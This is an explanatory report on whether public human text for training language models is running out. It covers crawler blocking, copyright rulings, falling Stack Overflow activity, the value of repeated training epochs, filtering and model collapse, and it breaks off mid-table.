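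Outsiders usually can't correct for this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation for 41 releases of models that anyone can download. The documentation for 37 included the amount of training data, but only three releases had an adequate breakdown by subject and only two by language. Between successive releases in the same model family, disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six, by their criteria. Meta listed the sources and their shares for the first Llama but published nothing equivalent for Llama 3.1.

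Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised its estimate of the stock since 2024. Based on published figures, no developer is close to using all of it. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is 12 per cent of the effective stock, or about a third of the unique text behind it, and some of those tokens weren't human text. The developers with the most compute could be much closer, but no public evidence settles whether they are. They could still plausibly run out around 2028, though that date looks early for everyone else.

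### What running out would mean

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's 2025 claim that all human data for AI training had been exhausted. When he made the claim, the largest training set in Epoch AI's list was 18 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of the effective stock. Musk may have known of larger ones at his own company, xAI. But the claim can't be literally true, because most private messages, for example, have never been available to AI developers.

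Villalobos and colleagues count public human text as used up in their forecast when a single training run uses as much as the whole effective stock. The text would still be there afterwards, and every later model could train on it, but developers could no longer improve the next model by giving it more public human text than the last one had.

They could still make the model larger, which would reduce only the part of the loss that is due to its size. By the corrected scaling law, that part is about 0.013 for a model trained on 300 trillion new tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Removing it completely would be worth about as much as an 80-fold increase in compute with unlimited text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers could get most of this benefit by using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, and that it would allow three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau.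 (The 300 trillion already includes the allowance for repetition, so the calculation treats repeated text as if it were new.)

Including private text from closed platforms and messaging apps could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the date when text runs out by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use private text on that scale, because doing so would violate people's privacy, much of the text is probably of low quality, and it is split among rival companies. They expected other approaches, such as synthetic data and more efficient learning, to keep progress going after 2030.

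Some kinds of text are also much scarcer than others, so no single date applies to all of them. Persian pages make up 0.7 per cent of Common Crawl. If they are as long as other pages and a fifth of them are good enough, they provide only about 180 billion usable unique tokens, roughly one per cent of what Llama 3 trained on. By the 2022 estimates, all the world's digitised books and scientific papers contain between 1.5 and 3.5 trillion tokens, so a developer with access to them could already use them all in a single training run.

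## How much of that text can developers obtain?

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens assumes that developers can train on any good page in Google's index. The actual supply is smaller because website owners can block crawlers, copyright law forbids some copying, and people now ask chatbots many questions that they used to post in public. Developers can add to the supply by scanning printed books, getting access to private text or paying people to write.

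### Websites that turn crawlers away

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save copies. A site owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. The file is only a request. The big search engines honour it, but publishers have accused several AI developers of ignoring it.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) checked about 14,000 websites whose text went into three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 of these sites supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. Using monthly copies from an internet archive, they traced each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as closed if it barred at least one of seven organisations (five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive)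 from all its pages.

| Text | Share on closed sites, 2023 | Share on closed sites, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three training sets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

The rise began in mid-2023, just after OpenAI introduced GPTBot, its crawler for training data. This definition makes the web look more closed than it was for most developers. On C4's largest sites, owners barred OpenAI from 25.9 per cent of the text, Anthropic from 13.3 per cent and Meta from 4.1 per cent. On 4.5 per cent of websites, owners mistakenly blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it doesn't use and left its actual crawler unblocked.

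Terms of service restricted far more of the text, between 45 and 55 per cent. Most crawlers ignore them, although the terms might matter in court.

If the same shares applied to the whole stock of text, obeying every robots.txt file would make it run out about a month sooner, and obeying all the terms of service would make it run out about ten months sooner. But the closed sites include many news sites and forums, which are hard to replace with shop pages. Blocking also doesn't affect copies that developers already have, such as C4, which comes from an April 2019 crawl. It therefore mainly limits access to new text, and mainly affects new companies and academics who have no old copies.

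Blocking has continued since the audit and is more common on popular sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the top million websites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, compared with 25.2 per cent of the top thousand. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their robots.txt files up to May 2025. Small companies that want attention often leave AI crawlers out of these files. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 82.1 per cent of 569 startups' sites didn't mention any.

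Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, can enforce a website's refusal of crawlers by not delivering the page. In July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, which in practice meant asking each new customer whether to let them in. More than a million customers had already chosen to block them. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) sets out stricter defaults for new sites from 15 September 2026. These defaults stop crawlers that collect training data from fetching pages with advertisements, but still let search crawlers fetch them.

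Google's crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, so a site that blocked it risked disappearing from search results. According to The Next Web (2026), this gave Google access to roughly twice as much data as its rivals. On the day the new defaults began, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a way for sites to refuse training and stay in search, under a scheme shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google and Apple honour the refusal, but that Microsoft's Bing had yet to add support for it in robots.txt.

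Sites that refuse AI crawlers are often willing to sell access. Some news sites block every major AI crawler except that of a company that has bought a licence, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. A rich developer can still obtain text through such deals. Cloudflare's payment scheme at first charged crawlers for each page they fetched, but The Next Web reports that it now pays publishers when their work shapes an AI system's answer, so it has less to do with training.

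### Buying books and scanning them

Copyright law can do more than robots.txt to stop a developer, but a US court ruling in 2025 left developers a legal way to obtain books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. He also found that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

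Other courts don't have to follow this ruling, and no higher court will review it because the case was settled. Two days after the ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal because it could damage the market for them.

For now, a developer in the United States has a good reason to buy used books, which cost a few dollars each. *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* (Landymore, 2026) describes companies buying old books in bulk, including rare ones, then scanning and destroying them. Some of the evidence is advertising by ISBNdb, which runs a large database of books and promotes printed books to AI developers as free of AI-written text.

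Scanning books improves the quality of training data more than it increases the quantity. A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 125 billion tokens, less than one per cent of what Llama 3 was trained on.

### Fewer questions in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

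| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones, so the real fall is probably steeper than it appears. The fall also began years before ChatGPT was released. Many programmers blame it on the site's practice of closing beginners' questions as duplicates.

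To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is not officially available, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Their model was:

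log(weekly posts) = site's usual level + effect of that week on all sites + β

The last term, β, applies only to Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. If all five sites would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, β measures ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. The sites followed similar trends before the release, which supports this assumption.

Posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. Relative to similar Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites, the fall averaged 15 per cent over that period and had reached 25 per cent by its end. The true effect was probably larger, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT despite restrictions on access. Mathematics sites would not work as a comparison today, because chatbots are now very good at mathematics.

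Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that votes on posts hardly changed and that experts cut back about as much as beginners, so the site was losing good posts as well as bad ones. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a later University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, which found that those with the highest reputations were leaving disproportionately. The earlier study measured expertise by number of posts, while the Auckland study used reputation.

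The loss is tiny when measured in tokens. Even at 300 tokens each, all 58 million posts that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues collected from Stack Overflow come to about 17 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of Llama 3's training set. The bigger problem is that a model can't learn from old posts how to fix a fault in software released last month. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a vice-president of the company replies that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with its disappearance. The old answers are still available, but they don't cover software released since.

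Programmers may be sharing less elsewhere too. *Coding Alone?* followed individuals on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and found that the link between how much they produced and how much they took part in public reviews and comments had weakened. A model can still learn a good deal about new software from the code itself, though code doesn't usually include the discussion of what went wrong.

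### How much new web text do people write?

The web keeps growing, partly because of text that AI systems write. In 2025, the marketing company Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the recent ones as mainly AI-written. Another marketing company, Ahrefs, checked 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent were entirely AI-written. Most pages mixed human and AI text, so the share of AI-written pages depends heavily on how much AI text a page must contain to count.

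Detectors look for statistical patterns, such as a preference for predictable words, that also appear in some people's writing. Graphite tested its detector on articles from before ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of them. An error of that size barely matters when the measured share is near half. Missed AI text is the bigger worry, because although the detector missed only 0.6 per cent of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o, the test didn't cover newer models or AI text that somebody had edited.

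Neither survey counts tokens, and one long forum thread may contain more useful text than a thousand automatically written product pages. Still, developers can no longer assume that a human wrote a new page, which makes text from before late 2022 more valuable. Whether training on AI-written text does harm is a separate question.

### The shortage of Chinese text

Chinese developers also have trouble obtaining text in their own language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites a W3Techs estimate that 1.3 per cent of websites are in Chinese, compared with 49 per cent in English. The estimate doesn't count what many Chinese speakers write inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin. The owners of these apps, Tencent and ByteDance, build AI models themselves and don't share the text with other developers. Chinese publishers have also started to forbid AI training on their text.

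In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, farming, self-driving cars and robots. These datasets could help with specialised systems, but they won't replace millions of ordinary conversations in Chinese. Chinese developers can also train on other languages, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages and dialects.

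### Private text

Private messages probably contain more text than the whole of Google's index, but developers can't simply take them. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that even its owner, Meta, can't read them. European law requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. Models also sometimes repeat parts of their training text, so a stranger could end up reading somebody's medical history.

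OpenMined, which builds tools for using private data, estimates that AI has used less than 0.01 per cent of the world's data, leaving more than 180 zettabytes. That is more than a billion times the size of Qwen3's training set, which takes up roughly 144 terabytes. Most of it must be video, images, sensor readings and copies, so the estimate is almost no help in judging how much text is left.

Nobody has a good count of the text in company records. OpenMined estimates that there are more than 360 million companies. If each had a million tokens of reports and emails, about as much as eight long novels, the total would exceed 300 trillion tokens. That average is only an assumption, though, and much of the text would be invoices. The records also belong to millions of owners, many of whom have promised customers or patients to keep them confidential. Companies increasingly let models look things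 up in their records while doing a task, but this doesn't add the records to any pretraining corpus.

Conversations with chatbots are easier for developers to get. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt is 50 words, which is a guess, that is about 46 trillion words a year. OpenAI can train on ordinary users' conversations unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't train on business customers' conversations. Some questions that people would once have posted on Stack Overflow are therefore still available for training, but only to the company that received them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could entrench whichever company attracted users first.

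### Paying people to write

A developer could in principle pay people to write new text. Someone who types 60 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year produces 7.2 million words, so ten million people would produce about 70 trillion words a year, or 90 trillion tokens. That would nearly double the supply of good, unique text, but would delay the date when text runs out by only about nine months. At $10 an hour, the work would cost $200 billion. The actual output would be lower, because people can't write useful text at 60 words a minute all day.

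Developers pay for small amounts of text that they can't find elsewhere. In October 2025, Mercor, a company that recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers for this work, said it was paying them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. Even if they typed without a pause for every paid hour, they would produce only about 23 billion words a year. Reuters reported that two larger suppliers of human data had even more revenue in 2024, with Surge AI earning more than $1 billion and Scale AI $870 million.

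A small amount of the right text can have a large effect. In 2022, OpenAI took tens of thousands of prompts and trained models on example answers that contractors wrote and on the contractors' rankings of the models' own answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers can also ask contractors to record things that people seldom write down, such as everything an engineer tried before finding the fault in a pump.

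## What is gained by training on the same text again?

A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text again. An epoch is one full pass through a corpus, and most early large language models were trained for only one. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes repeated passes over about 100 trillion unique tokens. How much training that text can support depends on how much a model gains from a second, fourth or fortieth epoch.

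### What four epochs are worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on samples of the web collection C4, some for hundreds of passes over the same text. The largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a held-out loss only 0.5 per cent higher when trained four times on 44 billion tokens than when trained once on 178 billion tokens of unrepeated text.

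They fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of extra epochs after the first.
- R* is a constant, which they estimated at 15.39.
- D' is the equivalent amount of new text, which replaces D in the Chinchilla scaling law.

The formula assumes that each epoch is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, which comes out at about 94 per cent. Adding up the epochs gives a total that approaches a ceiling. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens:

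| Epochs | Tokens processed (billions) | Equivalent new tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 373 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,517 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,639 |

Training for four epochs is nearly as good as having four times as much text, but 40 epochs are worth only about 15 times as much. The 300 trillion estimate includes a two- to fivefold increase for repeated training, which by this formula would take between two and about five and a half epochs.

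In this formula, more repetition always helps at least a little, but in practice some models got worse. For example, the loss of models trained for 44 epochs began to rise partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues removed runs like these before fitting the formula because it could not represent them.

### When repetition does harm

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each training run on repeated text with two others. Comparing it with a single epoch on the same text shows whether a developer with no other text should keep training. Comparing it with a single epoch on new text, with the same total number of tokens as the repeated run, shows how much the developer loses by not having new text.

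Their main set of models had between 23 and 361 million parameters and trained on web pages for up to 16 epochs. For each run, they worked out how much new text would have produced the same loss, then calculated:

value of a repeated token = (equivalent new text − U) / (D − U)

Here D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. Suppose a model trained four times on the same billion tokens performs as well as one trained on 3.4 billion different tokens. The three billion repeated tokens helped as much as 2.4 billion new ones would have, so each was worth 0.8 of a new token.

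A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. What happened after that depended on the amount of training per parameter. With 5 training tokens per parameter, eight epochs brought the average value of the repeated tokens down to zero or below. With 300 per parameter, it was still about 0.65. The average falls to a half at a critical number of epochs:

critical number ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

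N is the number of parameters. The formula gives between 5 and 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and between 10 and 11 at 300. These are averages, so the last of those epochs is worth less than half.

A negative value means the model would have had a lower loss if training had stopped after one epoch. This was true of about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check. No formula that converts repeats into an equivalent amount of new text can describe such a run, because the least it can count the repeats as is zero, which leaves the model with U tokens of text and the loss it had after one epoch.

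Lovelace and colleagues avoided the problem by counting repeated tokens as new and adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a model with more parameters per token can memorise more of its corpus. Chai and Xiong found that nearly the same quantity predicts how much worse a run on repeated text is than one on new text. The difference was 0.0203 × (R × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte, with R and U defined as before. A scaling law with a penalty of this kind fitted their runs with a typical error of 3 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for a formula that converts repeats into an equivalent amount of new text.

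The choice of formula affects how a developer should train a model. Lovelace and colleagues used three formulas to calculate the best model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, then trained the three resulting models. The losses below are converted from their reported perplexities.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law, counting repeats as new | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
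| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

### Do larger models need fewer epochs?

In another experiment, Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of epochs fell from 15.3 for a model with 127 million parameters to 3.6 for one with 2 billion. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that the best number rises slightly with model size. The two experiments held different things fixed, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

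| Study | What stayed fixed as the model grew | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | Unique tokens (1 billion) | Fell from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| Chai and Xiong | Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Total tokens per parameter (over 100) | Rose slightly |

The penalty depends on N/U, the ratio of model size to unique text. If the corpus stays the same and the model becomes 16 times larger, the penalty for each extra epoch is about 16 times as large. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, as the repeated text did in the experiments by Li and colleagues, N/U doesn't change. A developer who has already used all the good text can't expand the corpus this way, so a larger model should take fewer epochs.

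A disagreement about how to use extra compute on a fixed corpus has a similar explanation. Chai and Xiong advise increasing model size and epochs together until the loss stops improving, while Lovelace and colleagues eventually recommend larger models and fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong's advice comes from models with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, whereas the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the second table had only about 0.7.

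A third disagreement is about method. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that repeated tokens lose value as the amount of text per parameter rises, the opposite of what Chai and Xiong found. Qin et al. inferred the value of a repeat from a fitted scaling law. Where more text barely changes the loss, a tiny error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the equivalent amount of text. When Chai and Xiong tried this method on their own runs, they found no consistent trend. They prefer to estimate the value from measured losses, which is probably more reliable.

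According to Qin and colleagues, four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and larger models should train for fewer. For a model with 70 billion parameters and the same ratio, their constants imply that unlimited repetition would add the equivalent of only about 0.6 times the corpus, compared with 15 times under the 2023 formula. Their largest model had 600 million parameters, so this estimate extrapolates by a factor of more than 100 in model size.

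The kind of text matters too, though the results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that maths text was best repeated five or six times, code four or five, and Wikipedia and medical text three or four. They concluded that text on which models reach a lower loss can be repeated more. Chai and Xiong trained on seven sources separately and found that repetition did the most harm when a source's tokens were less varied. It harmed training on code the most and hardly affected training on books. Li and colleagues mixed the repeated text with plenty of new web pages, which may explain the difference.

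Scarce text can be repeated more times if it is mixed with plentiful text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models on mixtures such as a little German with a lot of English. The German text could be repeated as many as 15 to 20 times before further repetition stopped helping, because the model kept seeing new English text in between. This is useful for languages like Persian, where usable text is scarce. Larger models began to overfit the German sooner, but they still reached a lower loss on it.

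Repeats also need to be spaced out. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. That is about 40 times the increase their formula gives for four ordinary epochs at 20 tokens per parameter.

### Weight decay and ensembles

All these results depend on the training recipe, and most recipes were designed for text that a model sees once. One part of the recipe is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes individual passages harder to memorise. Developers usually set it to 0.1. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that models much too large for their corpus needed about 30 times that amount. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to 1.0 reduced their repetition penalty by about 70 per cent.

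Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, the lowest loss they reached was 3.75, and models beyond a certain size did worse. When they tuned the weight decay for each model size, larger models kept improving, towards a limit of 3.43.

An ensemble, a group of models trained separately from different random starting points, lowered the loss further. It predicts the next token by averaging its members' scores for each candidate. Members learn somewhat different things from the same text, so averaging cancels some of their errors. The projected loss falls to 3.17 as the number and size of the members keep growing.

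The paper's main claim is that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as many tokens to reach 3.17. That figure is a projection, since nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. For a single model of that size, increasing weight decay alone was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text. The projected saving was similar for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest tested.

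An ensemble of five models also takes five times as much compute to run as a single model. Kim and colleagues largely solved this by having an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then training a single model of the same size on that text and the original corpus. That model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

The paper also tests the approach on an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three maths tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens. This comparison overstates the benefit of repetition and ensembles, because the repeated runs also used better settings than the long run. A smaller batch size alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

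*q0* (2026) reports that an ensemble of eight models, each trained for 32 epochs, matched a simple baseline trained on about 10 times as much text. Its own method raised this to 12.9 times, using 960 epochs in total. Its baseline differs from the one Kim and colleagues used, so the two savings aren't comparable.

Training the five-model ensemble took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as training a model of the Chinchilla-recommended size once on the same 200 million tokens. Doing the equivalent with 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^31 operations, some 600 times the largest training run that Epoch AI forecast for 2028. Developers could use a scaled-down version, and extra weight decay requires almost no additional compute.

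### Do diffusion models learn more from each token?

Another proposal is to change the prediction task. A diffusion language model learns to predict tokens that are hidden at random in a passage, using the tokens that remain on both sides. The share hidden varies from almost none to all of them. Different tokens are hidden in each epoch, so the same text gives the model a new prediction problem each time.

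*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued that diffusion models overtake ordinary next-token (autoregressive) predictors when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. The finding holds under the paper's settings, but these included the usual weight decay of 0.1.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

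| Weight decay | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the advantage disappears. (The figure for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true loss, so the last row is close to a tie.)

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by changing one part of the training method at a time. They trained models with about 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. An ordinary next-token model averaged 46.8 per cent on six tests, and a diffusion model averaged 48.1. Hiding some of the input tokens from a next-token model raised its average to 48.0, so most of the diffusion model's advantage came from hiding tokens. Dropout, an old technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, gave a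 higher average of 51.3.

Random gaps are therefore useful, and a developer can add them without a diffusion model. Xu and colleagues added a second task to ordinary training, in which the model predicts the next token with some earlier tokens hidden. When combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Chai and Xiong instead varied the text by splitting words into different tokens each time. This raised the loss slightly at four epochs or fewer but lowered it a lot at 16.

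### A small clean corpus or a large messy one?

One widely used filter reduces a web collection of 240 trillion tokens to about 3.8 trillion. A stricter filter leaves less text, so a developer has to start repeating it sooner. At some point, it may be better to include lower-quality text than to keep repeating the text that passed the filter.

Strict filters make sense when compute is limited. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, because its team had earlier found that repeating high-quality text could beat one pass through a larger, worse corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues also got better test scores by keeping only the quarter of their text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and repeating it. Removing duplicated passages didn't help.

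In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared training on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with training on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1 per cent, or about 14 million tokens. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, even though the researchers measured loss on cleaner text.

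Large models could learn even from text that looks useless. Adding web pages with their words in random order lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model if it trained long enough. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the sentence, but "France" and "Paris" still appear together. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text written to look like good text could do real harm, though they didn't find much of it on the web.

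Sedova and colleagues found that the best quality filter became less strict as training went on. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, pages ranked in the top 5 per cent for quality, excluding the top 1 per cent, worked best. After that, a wider band that reached down to the top 10 per cent worked best. By 30 billion tokens, training on only the top 1 per cent, which meant repeating 26 million tokens many times, gave a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the wider band.

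For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter could become better than filtering at about 10^30 operations. That is 20 times the compute of the training run forecast for 2028, so developers have good reason to keep filtering for now. If the estimate is right, much of the text that the forecast excludes as unusable would eventually become useful. Using all the text instead of a fifth of it would increase the supply fivefold, which at past growth rates would delay the date when text runs out by less than two years.

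### From small experiments to the largest models

The largest controlled comparison of repeated and new text is still from 2023, and used a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 178 billion training tokens. That took about a thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The model repeated a set of 44 billion tokens, and Qwen3's training set is about 800 times as large. The newer formulas that allow for harm from repetition are based on models with at most about 2 billion parameters. Loopie trained on far more text, 2.28 trillion tokens including repeats, but there was no matching run on new text to measure any harm from the repetition.

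Extrapolating from these experiments can give contradictory answers. Suppose a developer trained a model with 20 trillion parameters for four epochs on 100 trillion unique tokens, or 20 training tokens per parameter. By the first formula from Chai and Xiong, four epochs is well below the critical number, so the average repeated token should be worth more than half a new one. By their second, repetition would raise the loss by about 0.012 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 in the units used for the scaling law. But under the corrected Chinchilla law, going from 100 to 400 trillion new tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.006, so the extra epochs would make the model worse. Even if strong weight decay cut the increase from repetition by 70 per cent, it would still be larger than that reduction. Both formulas fit the small models well, but at least one of them must become inaccurate by 20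 trillion parameters.

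## Can machine-written text take the place of human text?

When more passes over the same text stop helping, a developer can still train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. Only the cost of generating it limits the supply. Some synthetic data will end up in the corpus whether or not developers want it, because many new web pages are at least partly machine-written. The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse.

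### A copy of a copy

In the simplest case of model collapse, we repeatedly refit a bell curve to samples drawn from it. Suppose the heights of adults in a town follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). We measure 100 people, fit a curve to their heights and throw the measurements away. Then we draw 100 imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat.

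A sample is usually a little less spread out around its own mean than the population is around the true mean. With M people in each sample, every round therefore multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/M). After n rounds:

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/M)^n

For 100 people and 100 rounds, the average variance left is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent of the original. Most runs keep less, typically about 13 per cent, because a few with unusually high variance pull up the average.

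Statisticians can correct the variance estimate by dividing by M − 1 instead of the sample size M, which keeps the average variance over many runs constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even then the variance goes to zero in practically every run. The random changes multiply, and a fall of 50 per cent takes a rise of 100 per cent to undo. The mean also drifts at random. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this drift, not the shrinking variance, makes the expected distance between the fitted curve and the true one grow without limit.

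Rare things disappear first when models are trained on machine-written text. If one page in a million mentions some disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million pages, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a model trained only on those pages can't learn that the disease exists. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output no longer looks much like the original data and often has far less variety.

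Sampling error alone reduces variance slowly. Halving the expected variance takes about 0.7 × M generations of models, where M is the number of samples, so with a million samples it takes about 700,000 generations. Language models also make other kinds of errors, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how quickly the models get worse.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block, and trained the next model on the results. They repeated this for nine generations and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the loss.

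Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When each generation's training data included a random tenth of the real text, the models became only slightly worse.

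The models wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording and so removes variety faster than random sampling would. More importantly, in the run that produced the jackrabbits, each generation's text replaced all the earlier text.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous training text or was added to it. The table compares the two approaches by their loss on held-out stories.

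| Model | First generation | Fourth, text replaced | Fourth, text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, with sampling that favours likely words | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The models that kept the old text also had more text in total and so trained for more steps, which may explain why they improved slightly. This difference doesn't explain why the other models got worse. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old text with an equal amount of new synthetic text, the smallest model's loss still rose, to 2.18.

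They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Let c be the error after training once on real data:

| What each generation trains on | Error after n generations | Error after 100 |
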